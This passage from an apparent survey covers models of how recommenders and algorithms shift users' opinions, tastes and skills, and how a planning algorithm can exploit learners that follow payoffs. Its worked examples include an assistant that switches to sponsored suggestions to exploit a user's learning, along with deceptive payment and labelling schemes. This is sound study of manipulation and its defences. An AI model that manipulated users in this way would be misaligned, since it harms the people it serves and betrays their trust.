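Content at 1 moves this person's opinion only as far as 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, where the pull of the initial opinion balances the pull of the content. Content that stays 0.1 ahead of the person moves their opinion only to 0.1, because the content adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 each round and, at that point, the initial opinion takes the same amount away.

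This last result depends heavily on α. If γ stays at 0.2 and β offsets any change in α, the opinion settles at 0.02/α under the recommender that stays 0.1 ahead, which is 0.4 for α = 0.05. With α = 0, the opinion keeps moving until the platform runs out of more extreme content. De Pasquale and colleagues' opinion rule has no pull from the initial opinion, which is why their two people could drift to opposite extremes. Anyone using this family to study gradual radicalisation therefore needs an estimate of α. Data from a period of steady exposure can't show whether the initial opinion has a weak pull or the person is just slow to start changing, so the analyst also needs data from after the exposure stops, to see whether the person goes back.

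The averaging rule makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Content from the opposing side should move people's opinions towards it, and should move them more the further away they start. Rossi and colleagues defend the rule with experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before. This is reasonable evidence that people who talk to each other average their opinions, but weaker evidence that someone reading a headline averages their opinion with the headline's position.

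In Rossi and colleagues' model, a recommender shows a reader articles that are either for (a = +1) or against (a = −1) an issue, and a reader with opinion x clicks with probability (1 + xa)/2. With probability 1 − ε the recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far, and otherwise it shows the other one. Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline moves the reader's opinion whether or not they click. This keeps the reader's confirmation bias out of the update rule, so any lasting slant in the opinion has to come from the recommendations.

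For the neutral reader above, chance decides which side gets ahead first. Once the recommender has settled on +1, the average content is 1 − 2ε and the average opinion tends to half of that:

| Chance of showing the other side, ε | Average long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

More randomness protects the person's opinion but reduces clicks, the trade-off that Rossi and colleagues found in their simulations. A recommender that gains from changing opinions also raises a question about its objective. The trade-off may differ when people influence one another. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) adds a social network and content creators who adapt to their audience, and finds that balancing diversity against personalisation still counteracts clustering. It also cites a 2024 model in which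 the standard ways of promoting diversity were not enough.

### Users who stop clicking

A user who notices the influence can ignore the recommended content. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses the same averaging rule, but content affects the user's opinion only when the user clicks on it. In a round without a click, the opinion moves back towards its initial value.

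They assume that α is at least as large as β, so the weights 0.2 and 0.6 do not meet their condition. Any positive α brings the user back eventually, but when α is at least as large as β, each round without a click removes at least half of the remaining distance. Their numerical example uses α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, which leaves a weight of 0.55 for the content. The user starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, and the platform always recommends content at +1.

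Time is divided into blocks of eight rounds. The user clicks for the first part of each block and abstains for the rest, according to one of three policies. A passive user clicks every time. A second user halves the number of clicks after each block until none are left. A third cuts back by three clicks per block, but only while the opinion at the end of the block is more than 0.1 from where it started. The user's utility gives equal weight to the share of rounds with a click and to ending up close to the initial opinion. If every click is worth 1, the results are:

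| Policy | Long-run clicks per block | Opinion at the end of a block | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| Halve each time | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut back only if the opinion has moved | 2 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The third user does best, but the table doesn't show how much this user's opinion moves within each block. After the two clicks at the start of a block, the opinion is about 0.32, on the other side of neutral, and six rounds of abstaining bring it back. Because the utility depends only on the opinion at the end, someone who changes sides in every block counts as practically unmoved. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh acknowledge that opinions can drift further within a block. A modeller who cares about what the person does in the meantime, such as voting, should apply the penalty for drift in every round.

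The result also holds only if people's opinions recover on their own once they stop clicking. If opinions stay where the content moved them, abstaining can prevent further changes but can't reverse earlier ones.

### Tastes that content can repel

In averaging models, everyone who sees the same content ends up closer together. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from the opposite idea, that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's taste x and an item a are both arrows of length 1, with one coordinate for each feature, such as a film's genre. The person's rating of the item is the dot product x·a, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. After each item, the taste becomes

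x(t+1) ∝ x(t) + η(x(t)·a)a

where η is the person's sensitivity and the symbol ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. A negative rating reverses the sign of the second term and pushes the taste away.

Suppose η = 0.5 and two people repeatedly see the same item, which one initially rates 0.2 and the other −0.2. After five rounds their ratings are 0.84 and −0.84, and after ten they are almost 1 and −1, even though the recommendations are not personalised. To test this rule against the averaging rule, one could show the same content to people who mildly like it and people who mildly dislike it, and measure whether the gap between their ratings shrinks or grows.

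Such tests have to hold the amount of content constant. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), recommendations raised a polarisation score of 0.64 by between 0.05 and 0.12. But they also gave the agents more to read, and the differences shrank when the number of exposures was equal. The experiment illustrates the need for this control, but it is not evidence about people because the agents were language models.

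In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can easily please a person by picking any item with a positive rating and showing it for ever, because the person's rating of it will rise towards 1. Regret is the reward a player misses compared with some benchmark, which here is a rating of 1 in every round. For the person who starts at 0.2, total regret is about 3.1 after 20 rounds and barely higher after a million. Choosing the best item instead of a mediocre one reduces total regret by only a fixed amount.

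The drawback is that tastes converge on whatever the recommender shows. If each person gets the item nearest their taste and there are fewer items than people, the variety of tastes shrinks, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They therefore consider a different goal of keeping a person's taste where it started. Always showing the closest item doesn't achieve this, because the taste still moves to that item and stays there.

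Mixing items at random can keep a person's taste near its original direction. For example, a taste might point north, with one item 30 degrees to the east and another 30 degrees to the west. Either item shown alone would pull the taste 30 degrees away from north. If the recommender picks between them by coin toss, the pulls cancel on average, and small deviations from north shrink. If the items are 60 degrees to either side, small deviations grow, because a person who leans towards one item starts to dislike the other. The limit in this symmetrical case is 45 degrees. In general, the original taste must be the direction the mixture reinforces most strongly, which is the leading eigenvector of the average of aaᵀ.

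Dean and Morgenstern prove that total drift then grows only logarithmically with time, provided the person also becomes less sensitive to recommendations as they see more of them. If sensitivity stays constant, the person's taste keeps fluctuating. The recommender must also know the person's original taste, and every rating it collects to learn this changes their taste a little.

### Boredom, recovery and departure

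Attraction to liked content reinforces itself, but people also get bored and want something less the more often they see it. The usual models of boredom are versions of the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. In a standard bandit, each arm has a fixed average reward. In a rested bandit, an arm's reward changes only when the learner chooses it, and in a restless bandit, rewards change regardless of what the learner does.

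Neither fits a viewer who tires of an item and recovers during a break from it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) gives each item, or arm, its own satiation level, which rises by a smaller amount with each showing and decays when the item isn't shown. Dean and colleagues' bored viewer instead responded to the quality of videos in general.

For example, let x be a viewer's satiation with comedy, starting at 0. Showing comedy changes x to 0.5(x + 1), and a round without comedy changes it to 0.5x. Comedy yields a reward of 10 − 6x, and news always yields 6. If comedy is shown every round, its rewards are 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on, approaching 4.

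A learner that assumes fixed rewards shows news once, then comedy once, and from then on shows whichever has the higher average. After six comedies in a row, their average is 5.97, so it switches to news permanently. Its estimate for comedy changes only when it shows comedy, so the estimate stays at 5.97 even after comedy has recovered. Occasional exploration doesn't help much. A comedy after a long break earns 10 and lifts the average above 6, but the learner then shows five more, and because those six also average 5.97, it switches back to news.

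The learner has nevertheless done almost as well as the best single choice, since news alone earns 6 and comedy alone earns 4 in the long run. Low regret against the best fixed arm is therefore no sign of success in this setting. Alternating the two earns 7 per round, because comedy is worth 8 when every other round is a break. To find this schedule, a learner has to estimate how fast satiation builds up and fades, so it needs observations after breaks of different lengths. Those observations also test the model. If enjoyment fails to return after a long break, the item has worn out for good, and if it rises with repetition, an attraction model is the better choice. (The order effect in Leqi and colleagues' comics experiment doesn't by itself single out satiation.)

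In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), dissatisfied users may also leave for good, so the policy affects how long the interaction lasts. Suppose a user leaves with probability 0.5 each time they don't click. Repeatedly showing an item with a click probability of 0.6 then yields an average of 0.6/(0.4 × 0.5) = 3 clicks before the user leaves, while an item with a probability of 0.8 yields 8. A click rate that is one third higher produces nearly three times as many clicks. A learner that compares these items by clicks per showing will rank them correctly but badly underestimate the difference in total clicks.

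When there are different types of user, an algorithm can lose users while learning which type they are. Suppose half the users click on item A with probability 0.8 and on item B with probability 0.2, the other half do the reverse, and users leave for good with probability 0.5 each time they don't click. Always showing A yields an average of 4.25 clicks per user. Showing A once, then staying with it after a click or switching to B otherwise, yields about 5.4. However, half of the users who don't click on A the first time leave before the algorithm can show them B.

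Ben-Porat and colleagues show that a known bandit algorithm is optimal when all users are of one type. For two types, where naive approaches fail, they give an algorithm whose total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the regret per user tends to zero. The model assumes that users who leave never return, which is worth checking. If users come back after a month, a model with recovery fits better, and the platform can experiment more.

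### Menus and memory

Recommenders usually offer a menu of several items and let the person choose. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a person whose preferences depend on all their past choices. The state x is a memory vector of each item's share of past choices. A preference model turns this vector into a positive score for each item, and the person picks an item from the menu with probability equal to its score divided by the menu's total score. The recommender starts without access to the preference model, and the rewards it gets for each item can change arbitrarily from round to round. The recommender must also keep the person's choices diverse, as measured by entropy.

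Suppose a person chooses from menus of two items, drawn from a set of three, and each item's score is 0.5 plus half its share of their past choices. Someone who has only chosen item 1 gives it a score of 1 and the others 0.5, and so picks it two thirds of the time when it is on the menu. Someone who has split their choices evenly between items 2 and 3 gives those 0.75 each and item 1 a score of 0.5, and so picks item 1 40% of the time when it is on the menu.

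Memory also becomes harder to change over time. If the person picked item 1 in 50 of the first 100 rounds, its share halves only after another 100 rounds without picking it. A recommender that steers someone towards a few items early on therefore can't quickly steer them away when rewards change.

This makes some benchmarks unattainable. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret against the best fixed way of drawing menus, even if it is given the exact preference model. To match that benchmark in later rounds, the recommender may have to make an irreversible commitment early, before it has the data to identify the best one. The best pattern of choices available to a person with a perfectly balanced memory is also too demanding a benchmark, because producing that pattern unbalances the memory and can make the pattern unavailable.

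The algorithm can match a benchmark limited to patterns of choice that some mix of menus can produce whatever the person's memory. In the example, no such pattern gives item 1 more than 40% of choices. The algorithm's total regret against the best sufficiently diverse pattern grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

This guarantee is relative to a modest benchmark. A recommender that always offers item 1 alongside a randomly chosen other item would eventually bring item 1's share to about 56%, well above the benchmark's 40%. If item 1 stayed the most profitable throughout, an algorithm could have no regret against the benchmark and still earn much less than that simple policy.

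The guarantee has two further conditions. Every item must keep a minimum score, so that the person never rules anything out. The recommender must also be able to learn the preference model from behaviour near a single memory, because visiting widely different memories can take exponentially many rounds. Polynomials of limited degree meet this second condition, but piecewise functions, including common neural networks, do not. The method would therefore fail for a person whose behaviour changes abruptly once an item passes some share of their choices. For people who do fit, Agarwal and Brown conclude that when no item is ever too unpopular, nearly all highly diverse patterns are within the benchmark, so requiring diversity makes the recommender's learning problem easier.

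### Skill and reliance

With an assistant, the state that changes may be what the person can do alone. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, track two quantities: a person's skill x, from 0 to 1, and the share p of tasks they delegate to an AI with fixed skill m. Practice raises skill and disuse lowers it:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − p)(1 − x) − Δpx]

The first term in the brackets represents learning from the tasks the person still does, which slows as skill approaches 1. The second represents forgetting, with strength Δ. If p is fixed, learning outweighs forgetting when skill is below (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), and the reverse is true above it, so everyone who starts with some skill ends up at that level.

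In practice people adjust how much they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi assume that they compare results, with squared error as the measure:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − x)² − (1 − m)²]

Delegation rises when the AI does better than the person and falls when it does worse, at a speed set by κ. Changes in delegation and skill now reinforce each other. Someone slightly worse than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, while the reverse happens to someone slightly better. In the long run, a person either keeps full skill and delegates nothing or loses all skill and delegates everything, depending on which side of a boundary between these outcomes they start.

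Take two people with skill 0.5, the same as the AI's, and let Δ = 2. They differ only in how much they delegate at first.

| Initial delegation | Long-run skill if delegation stays fixed | Long-run skill if delegation adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0 |

At this skill level, the boundary is a delegation of one third. A person who delegates slightly less than this still learns more than they forget and soon overtakes the AI, while one who delegates slightly more loses skill overall and soon falls behind it.

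A better AI lowers the boundary. With m = 0.8, even a person as skilled as the AI has to delegate less than 11% to reach full skill, and the limit is no higher for anyone less skilled. The person above who started with 30% delegation now ends up with no skill, although at first their average squared error is 0.19, lower than the 0.25 they would have had alone.

How bad this outcome is depends on the model's assumption that everyone eventually reaches perfect skill without AI, which makes even an excellent AI look worse in the long run. A person who would never get beyond 0.6 alone could produce better work indefinitely by delegating to an AI with skill 0.8, though they would be helpless without it. The complete loss of skill is also an extreme case. If people learn something from the AI's output, the lower outcome rises above zero, but Huang and Vishnoi still find two outcomes. They find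 the same pattern with other error measures and with several skills, mostly in simulations. The mechanism disappears when the AI's results depend entirely on the user's own skill, because the AI then never outperforms the user.

The evidence for the forgetting term is limited. Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics, including one of high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which AI improved immediate performance but people remembered less or did worse once they no longer had it. These studies support the idea that people learn less from tasks they delegate, but do not show that people lose skills they already had or that two long-run outcomes exist.

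Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) state in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that lasting decline is a modelling hypothesis. One of the longer studies they discuss, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. Participants who used a language model recalled quotations less well immediately afterwards and showed lower connectivity in brain recordings during the task, but neither result establishes permanent harm.

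Jolakoski and colleagues model two abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, each of which supports the other. AI can strengthen or weaken these links. Strengthening any single link made both abilities settle at a higher level, and weakening it made both settle lower. The modeller chooses whether AI strengthens or weakens a link, so the model can describe improvement or decline but can't predict which will happen.

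*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring skill loss by testing people regularly with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their score by the time between tests. Someone whose score falls from 70% to 64% in six months is losing one percentage point a month. In the paper's simulation, even without skill loss, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. They outperformed it only when the model included an extra term through which the person's skill improved the joint result. A stable score on these tests therefore wouldn't show that the collaboration works well.

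The tests need randomly chosen tasks, as Huang and Vishnoi point out, because people who keep the easy tasks for themselves will look more skilled than they are. Repeating such tests over many months could also refute the two-outcome model. The results would count against it if early reliance did not predict later unaided performance among people who started with the same skill, or if a more capable AI did not move the tipping point.

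## Modelling a person who learns from payoffs

In the models of taste and skill, exposure and practice change people whether or not they benefit. People also learn from payoffs. A driver who works for several delivery apps can track what each has paid and drive more for those that have paid well, without knowing how the apps set their rates. Game theorists model such a person as a player who shifts towards actions that have done well, and ask how much an algorithm that plans ahead can gain from this.

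The person's state x is now a list of running totals, one for each action open to them. In each round the update rule adds to every total what that action would have paid, and the observation rule turns the totals into a choice y. (Other versions cover people who see only the payoff of the action they took.)

### Regret and swap regret

Write v(a, y) for the person's payoff when the algorithm plays a and the person plays y. The person's regret after T rounds is how much more they would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight:

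regret = max over j of Σ v(a(t), j) − Σ v(a(t), y(t))

A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero as T grows, whatever the other player does. Swap regret is a stricter measure, because it allows a separate replacement for each action, such as "whenever I played Right, I should have played Mid":

swap regret = max over σ of Σ v(a(t), σ(y(t))) − Σ v(a(t), y(t))

Here σ is any rule that gives each action a replacement. Swap regret is at least as large as regret, since σ may replace every action with the same action.

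The simplest learner, follow the leader, picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which it does badly. There are two actions, and in each round the one the learner picks yields 0 while the other yields 1. After 1,000 rounds the learner has earned nothing, although choosing one of the actions every time would have earned at least 500. Every deterministic learner has this weakness, so no-regret rules have to randomise. The best-known rule, exponential weights, multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for each point the action would have earned, and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. If the factor is tuned to the number of rounds, T, average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where k is the number of actions and h is the range of payoffs. For three actions with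 payoffs between −1 and 1, this bound is about 0.13 after 1,000 rounds.

Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning that they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, if an action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as T grows. Follow the leader is mean-based too, and is a convenient substitute for these rules in calculations by hand.

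### A game worked through

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a small game to show that an algorithm can exploit mean-based learners. The version below changes one payoff to 0.1. The algorithm picks the row, the person picks the column, and the algorithm's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
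| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value V, the most the algorithm can earn per round from a fixed strategy to which the person responds optimally. If the algorithm plays Down with probability q, the person expects 0.1 − 1.1q from Left, 2q − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right.

- For q below 1/11, the person plays Left and the algorithm earns 0.
- For q between 1/11 and 1/2, the person plays Right and the algorithm earns 4q − 2, which is at most 0.
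- For q above 1/2, the person plays Mid and the algorithm loses 2.

No fixed strategy earns more than 0, so V = 0. Suppose instead that the algorithm plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a person who follows the leader.

| Rounds | Algorithm plays | Person plays | Algorithm earns | Person earns | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
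| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

During the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the algorithm switches to Down, Left loses 1 a round and its lead of 50 is gone after 50 rounds. The person then moves to Right, because Mid is still at −450. Mid is the best answer to Down, but its total catches up with Right's only in the last round. The algorithm collects 2 points in each of the 450 rounds of Right. (Ties occur in rounds 1 and 551, and breaking them differently changes the result by a few points at most.)

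The person's total payoff is 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have paid 0, and always playing Left would have paid −450, so their regret is zero. But in all 450 rounds where the person played Right, the algorithm played Down, so Mid would have paid 1 each time. Replacing Left with another action gains nothing, so swap regret is 450.

The scheme works only once per person. If the interaction continued, the algorithm would have to play Up for 4,500 rounds to bring Left's total back from −450 to 0, losing 2 in each round while the person played Right. The scheme therefore requires a rough estimate of when the person will leave. A platform with a steady flow of new users could repeat it with each of them.

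Follow the leader is not a no-regret rule, so the example needs checking with one that is. The results below are for the same half-and-half schedule against exponential weights.

| Learner | Rounds | Algorithm's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Exponential weights, factor of 1.105 per point | 1,000 | 0.73 |
| Exponential weights, factor suited to 1,000 rounds (1.016) | 1,000 | 0.26 |
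| Exponential weights, factor suited to 100,000 rounds (1.0017) | 100,000 | 0.80 |

A cautious learner takes a long time to settle on Left, and the algorithm loses 2 in each round of the first half in which the learner plays anything else. This caution removes most of the gain over 1,000 rounds but little of it over 100,000, even though the learner is more cautious in the longer game.

### What protects a learner

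Deng and colleagues prove that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner by repeating a suitable fixed strategy. They assume the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of the others always matches or beats. Whether the algorithm can get more than V depends on the learner and the game.

| Situation | Algorithm's long-run average |
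|---|---|
| Payoffs of the two players always add up to the same number; no-regret learner | At most V |
| Person has two actions; no-regret learner | At most V |
| No-swap-regret learner | At most V |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | Above V in some games |

The proof for no-swap-regret learners groups the rounds by the action the person played. Low swap regret means that each action was nearly a best response to the algorithm's average behaviour in the rounds where the person used it. By the definition of V, the algorithm therefore can't average noticeably more than V in any group. In the worked game, the person fails this condition in the 450 rounds where they play Right. An ordinary no-regret learner with only two actions also has low swap regret, so the algorithm can exploit such a learner only if the person has at least three actions.

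Low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee that the algorithm can't earn more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learning rule ever suffers swap regret R, there is a game in which an algorithm can earn R/2 more than that value over the whole interaction. The proof tailors this game to the learner's weakness, and the game may need to give the algorithm 2^N actions if the person has N. A learner with high swap regret may therefore not be exploitable in the game it is playing.

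Even the algorithm's guaranteed minimum holds only against a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the algorithm gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value.

### When the person has private information

Low swap regret gives less protection when the person knows something that the algorithm does not. Mansour and colleagues call this private information the person's type. A shopper's type might be how much they value a product, and it can change from round to round.

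For example, suppose an assistant gives either honest or sponsored suggestions each day. On half the days the person is busy, and either follows the suggestion or searches alone. On the other days they are browsing, and look at either articles or deals. The assistant can't tell which kind of day it is. Its payoff is again listed first.

| | Busy: follow | Busy: search | Browsing: articles | Browsing: deals |
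|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Sponsored | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

No fixed mix earns the algorithm more than 0.5 a day. For example, a mix that is half honest and half sponsored earns 0.5 on busy days, when the person is only just willing to follow, and 0.5 on browsing days, when they look at deals.

Now the algorithm is honest for 500 days and sponsored for 500, and the person follows the leader separately on the two kinds of day. On busy days they follow throughout, because 250 good experiences outweigh the bad ones until the end. This earns the algorithm 250. On browsing days they look at articles for the first 250 days and another 25, then switch to deals for the last 225. This earns the algorithm 250 + 225 = 475. The total is 725, or 0.725 a day.

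The person has no swap regret on busy days or browsing days considered separately. They have two actions on each kind of day, and replacing either action with the other would not have paid more. The loss appears only when both kinds of day are considered together. For about 450 days their plan was "follow when busy, deals when browsing", and the suggestions were sponsored throughout. Using "search when busy, deals when browsing" on those days would have earned them about 225 more.

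Mansour and colleagues' polytope swap regret detects this because it considers replacing whole plans, each of which sets an action for every type. If the person mixes several plans, the measure splits the mix in whichever way makes the regret smallest. A person with low polytope swap regret limits the algorithm to its Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for this limit, but they prove this only for a weaker measure. Achieving low polytope swap regret also takes a lot of computation, because the running time of their method grows with the number of plans. With three actions and ten types, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans.

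### The deception bonus

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study learners who respond only to how often the algorithm has played each action. They define the deception bonus as the most an algorithm can earn from any sequence of actions, minus the most it can earn from a fixed strategy that the other player knows. Random play doesn't count as deception under this definition if the probabilities are fixed and public. In the paper's example game, the bonus is at least 900.

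In one of their examples, the algorithm can keep deceiving the person forever. The person tries to match the algorithm's choice of heads or tails, winning 1 from it for a match and losing 1 to it otherwise. They can also sit out, which earns them a tiny amount. The algorithm alternates between heads and tails. A person who follows the leader sits out whenever the counts are equal, and otherwise bets on the side that is one ahead while the algorithm plays the other. The algorithm therefore wins 1 every second round, whereas no fixed strategy could earn it anything. This person is not a no-regret learner, since sitting out every round would have earned them much more.

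Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the usual size of the bonus by generating 500 random games for each setting and computing the best deception against follow the leader. The average bonus was substantial when one player's gain was the other's loss, and it grew with the number of actions. It was consistently low when the two players' payoffs were independent, perhaps because such games often contain an outcome that suits both. This is somewhat reassuring about games that arise by chance, but less so about a platform, because the platform helps set the payoffs.

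### How hard it is to plan the best deception

When the person is a mean-based learner, the algorithm faces a control problem. Deng and colleagues treat the person's running totals as a point in space. The algorithm's actions move this point, and the point's position determines what the person does next. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked whether any efficient method for finding it exists.

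Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every game, a sequence of actions whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This holds even if the algorithm knows the learning rule and both players' payoffs, and even if it can randomise. The proof builds a game from a graph. The algorithm can gain from a point in the graph only after using some rounds to prepare it, and if it prepares two linked points, the learner tends to move to actions that give the algorithm nothing. A good sequence therefore depends on finding a large set of points with no links between them, which is hard to do even approximately.

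Planning against a no-regret learner is easy when one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the algorithm works out the probabilities of the learner's next actions and plays the single action that does best against them. This earns at least the game's value every round, and no plan can beat that value, summed over all rounds, by more than the learner's total regret. If total regret is at most 60 points, this rule earns within 60 points of the best plan.

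However, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning against follow the leader is hard even in games of this kind. The two results are compatible because follow the leader can have large regret, so the simple rule may do much worse than the best plan.

Such proofs concern the worst case as games grow. For small games, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that fills in a table with one entry for every combination of action counts. The worked game has two actions for the algorithm and 1,000 rounds, so the table has about 500,000 entries, which a computer can fill in easily. With ten actions and the same number of rounds, it would have more than 10²³ entries. Some games with few actions still require long plans. In one of their constructions, the algorithm has five actions and needs 12,901 rounds to earn anything.

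### Learning about the learner

The results so far assume that the algorithm knows the person's payoffs. Learning them can be slow, because a mean-based learner reacts to its whole history and takes many rounds to reveal how it would respond to something new. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 result by William Brown and colleagues. For some mean-based learners, the number of rounds needed to approach the Stackelberg value grows exponentially with the number of the algorithm's actions. No-swap-regret learners, which are the hardest to exploit, reveal their payoffs faster, and a polynomial number of rounds is enough.

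Handina and colleagues study an algorithm that has a machine-learned simulator of the person. If the simulator learns from its own payoffs reasonably fast and implies nearly the right Stackelberg value, the algorithm can reach the Stackelberg value in a polynomial number of interactions, including those with the simulator. The result does not cover exceeding that value, but it may be the most practically important one in the area for a platform with records of millions of users.

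The guarantee requires a simulator known to be good. When the quality of its advice is unknown, no method can guarantee, in every game and against every no-regret learner, both that the algorithm comes close to the Stackelberg value if the advice is accurate and that it has no regret if the advice is inaccurate. In games where each player has two actions, the algorithm can often check the advice quickly by trying strategies just to either side of the predicted tipping point and seeing whether the person responds differently. In larger games, checking the advice can take as long as finding the strategy without it.

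### Persuasion and contracts

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, apply the same ideas to a person who learns how to respond to an algorithm's messages or payments. In one-round persuasion, the prosecutor had to commit to a design that the judge knew. A learning judge can respond without knowing the design, by tracking how convictions after each kind of report have turned out. An algorithm that sticks to one rule can therefore approach the same value without commitment, because the judge learns from the rule's past results.

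How close the algorithm gets to the benchmark depends on how precisely the person learns. With 30% of defendants guilty, the committed prosecutor won convictions in 60% of cases. Suppose the judge gains 1 from convicting a guilty defendant, loses 1 from convicting an innocent one, and may fall short of the optimal response by up to 0.01 per case on average. By Lin and Chen's bound, the prosecutor can then guarantee convictions in only about 46% of cases. In general, if the person's average regret is δ, the algorithm may fall short of the benchmark by an amount of order √δ. If the person has average swap regret δ and no private information, the algorithm can exceed the benchmark only by an amount of order δ.

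An algorithm can exploit mean-based learners here too. A slightly modified version of Lin and Chen's example uses the payoffs of the worked game, except that Mid earns the algorithm 0 in both rows. Each row is equally likely, and the algorithm attaches one of two labels to the row that is drawn. No fixed labelling earns the algorithm more than 0.

For 500 rounds the algorithm uses label 1 for Up and label 2 for Down, so the person learns to answer label 1 with Left and label 2 with Mid. The algorithm then swaps the labels. After label 1, the person keeps playing Left for 25 rounds, then plays Right for the other 225, which earns the algorithm 450. After label 2, they keep playing Mid, because Mid's total of 250 takes 250 rounds to run down. Swapping the labels therefore earns the algorithm an average of 0.45 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

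Something similar is possible with contracts. Suppose a platform pays a worker a share of what each job brings in. Hard work brings in 5 and takes effort the worker values at 1.5, light work brings in 3 and takes effort valued at 0.5, and the worker can also do nothing. The most the platform can keep with a fixed share is 2.5 per job. It can do this by paying one half, which leads the worker to work hard, or one sixth, which leads to light work.

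If the platform pays one half for 300 jobs and then nothing for 600, hard work and light work each have a total payoff of 300 when the pay stops. After that, each job lowers the total for hard work by 1.5 and the total for light work by 0.5, so a worker who follows the leader switches to light work and continues unpaid until its total reaches zero. The platform makes about 300 × 2.5 + 600 × 3 = 2,550, compared with 2,250 from the best fixed share. The worker ends with nothing, whereas a steady share of one half would have left them with 900.

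If hard work and idleness were the only options, the platform would gain nothing from the scheme, consistent with the result for two actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention a stronger result from 2018 by Mark Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller takes almost all the gains from trade with a mean-based buyer.

### Do people learn like this?

No real worker would do 600 unpaid jobs just because the first 300 paid well. The example follows the model, so this unrealistic result is evidence against the model, at least for changes this abrupt.

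Lin and Chen point to evidence that people often fail to best respond, and call no-regret learning a mild assumption. It is mild as a claim about results, since many ways of learning lead to low regret. But exploitation depends on the much more specific assumption that people give old experience the same weight as new, and failing to best respond is not evidence that they do.

The algorithm's gain depends heavily on how much the person remembers. If the person in the worked game remembers only the last 100 rounds, then after a long spell of Up, Left's total is 10 and Mid's is −100. When the algorithm switches to Down, the person plays Left for 10 rounds and Right for about 40 before Mid's total catches up. The scheme now earns about 80 points instead of 900, even with perfect timing. In other games, an algorithm can still gain by deceiving forgetful people, so a short memory isn't a general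 defence.

An experiment could distinguish a mean-based learner from one with a 100-round memory by varying the length of the first phase. The mean-based learner takes longer to react after a longer first phase, needing 50 rounds after 500 rounds of Up and 100 after 1,000. The learner with a 100-round memory takes 10 rounds in both cases. Laboratory games against adaptive machines would be a natural setting for this experiment.

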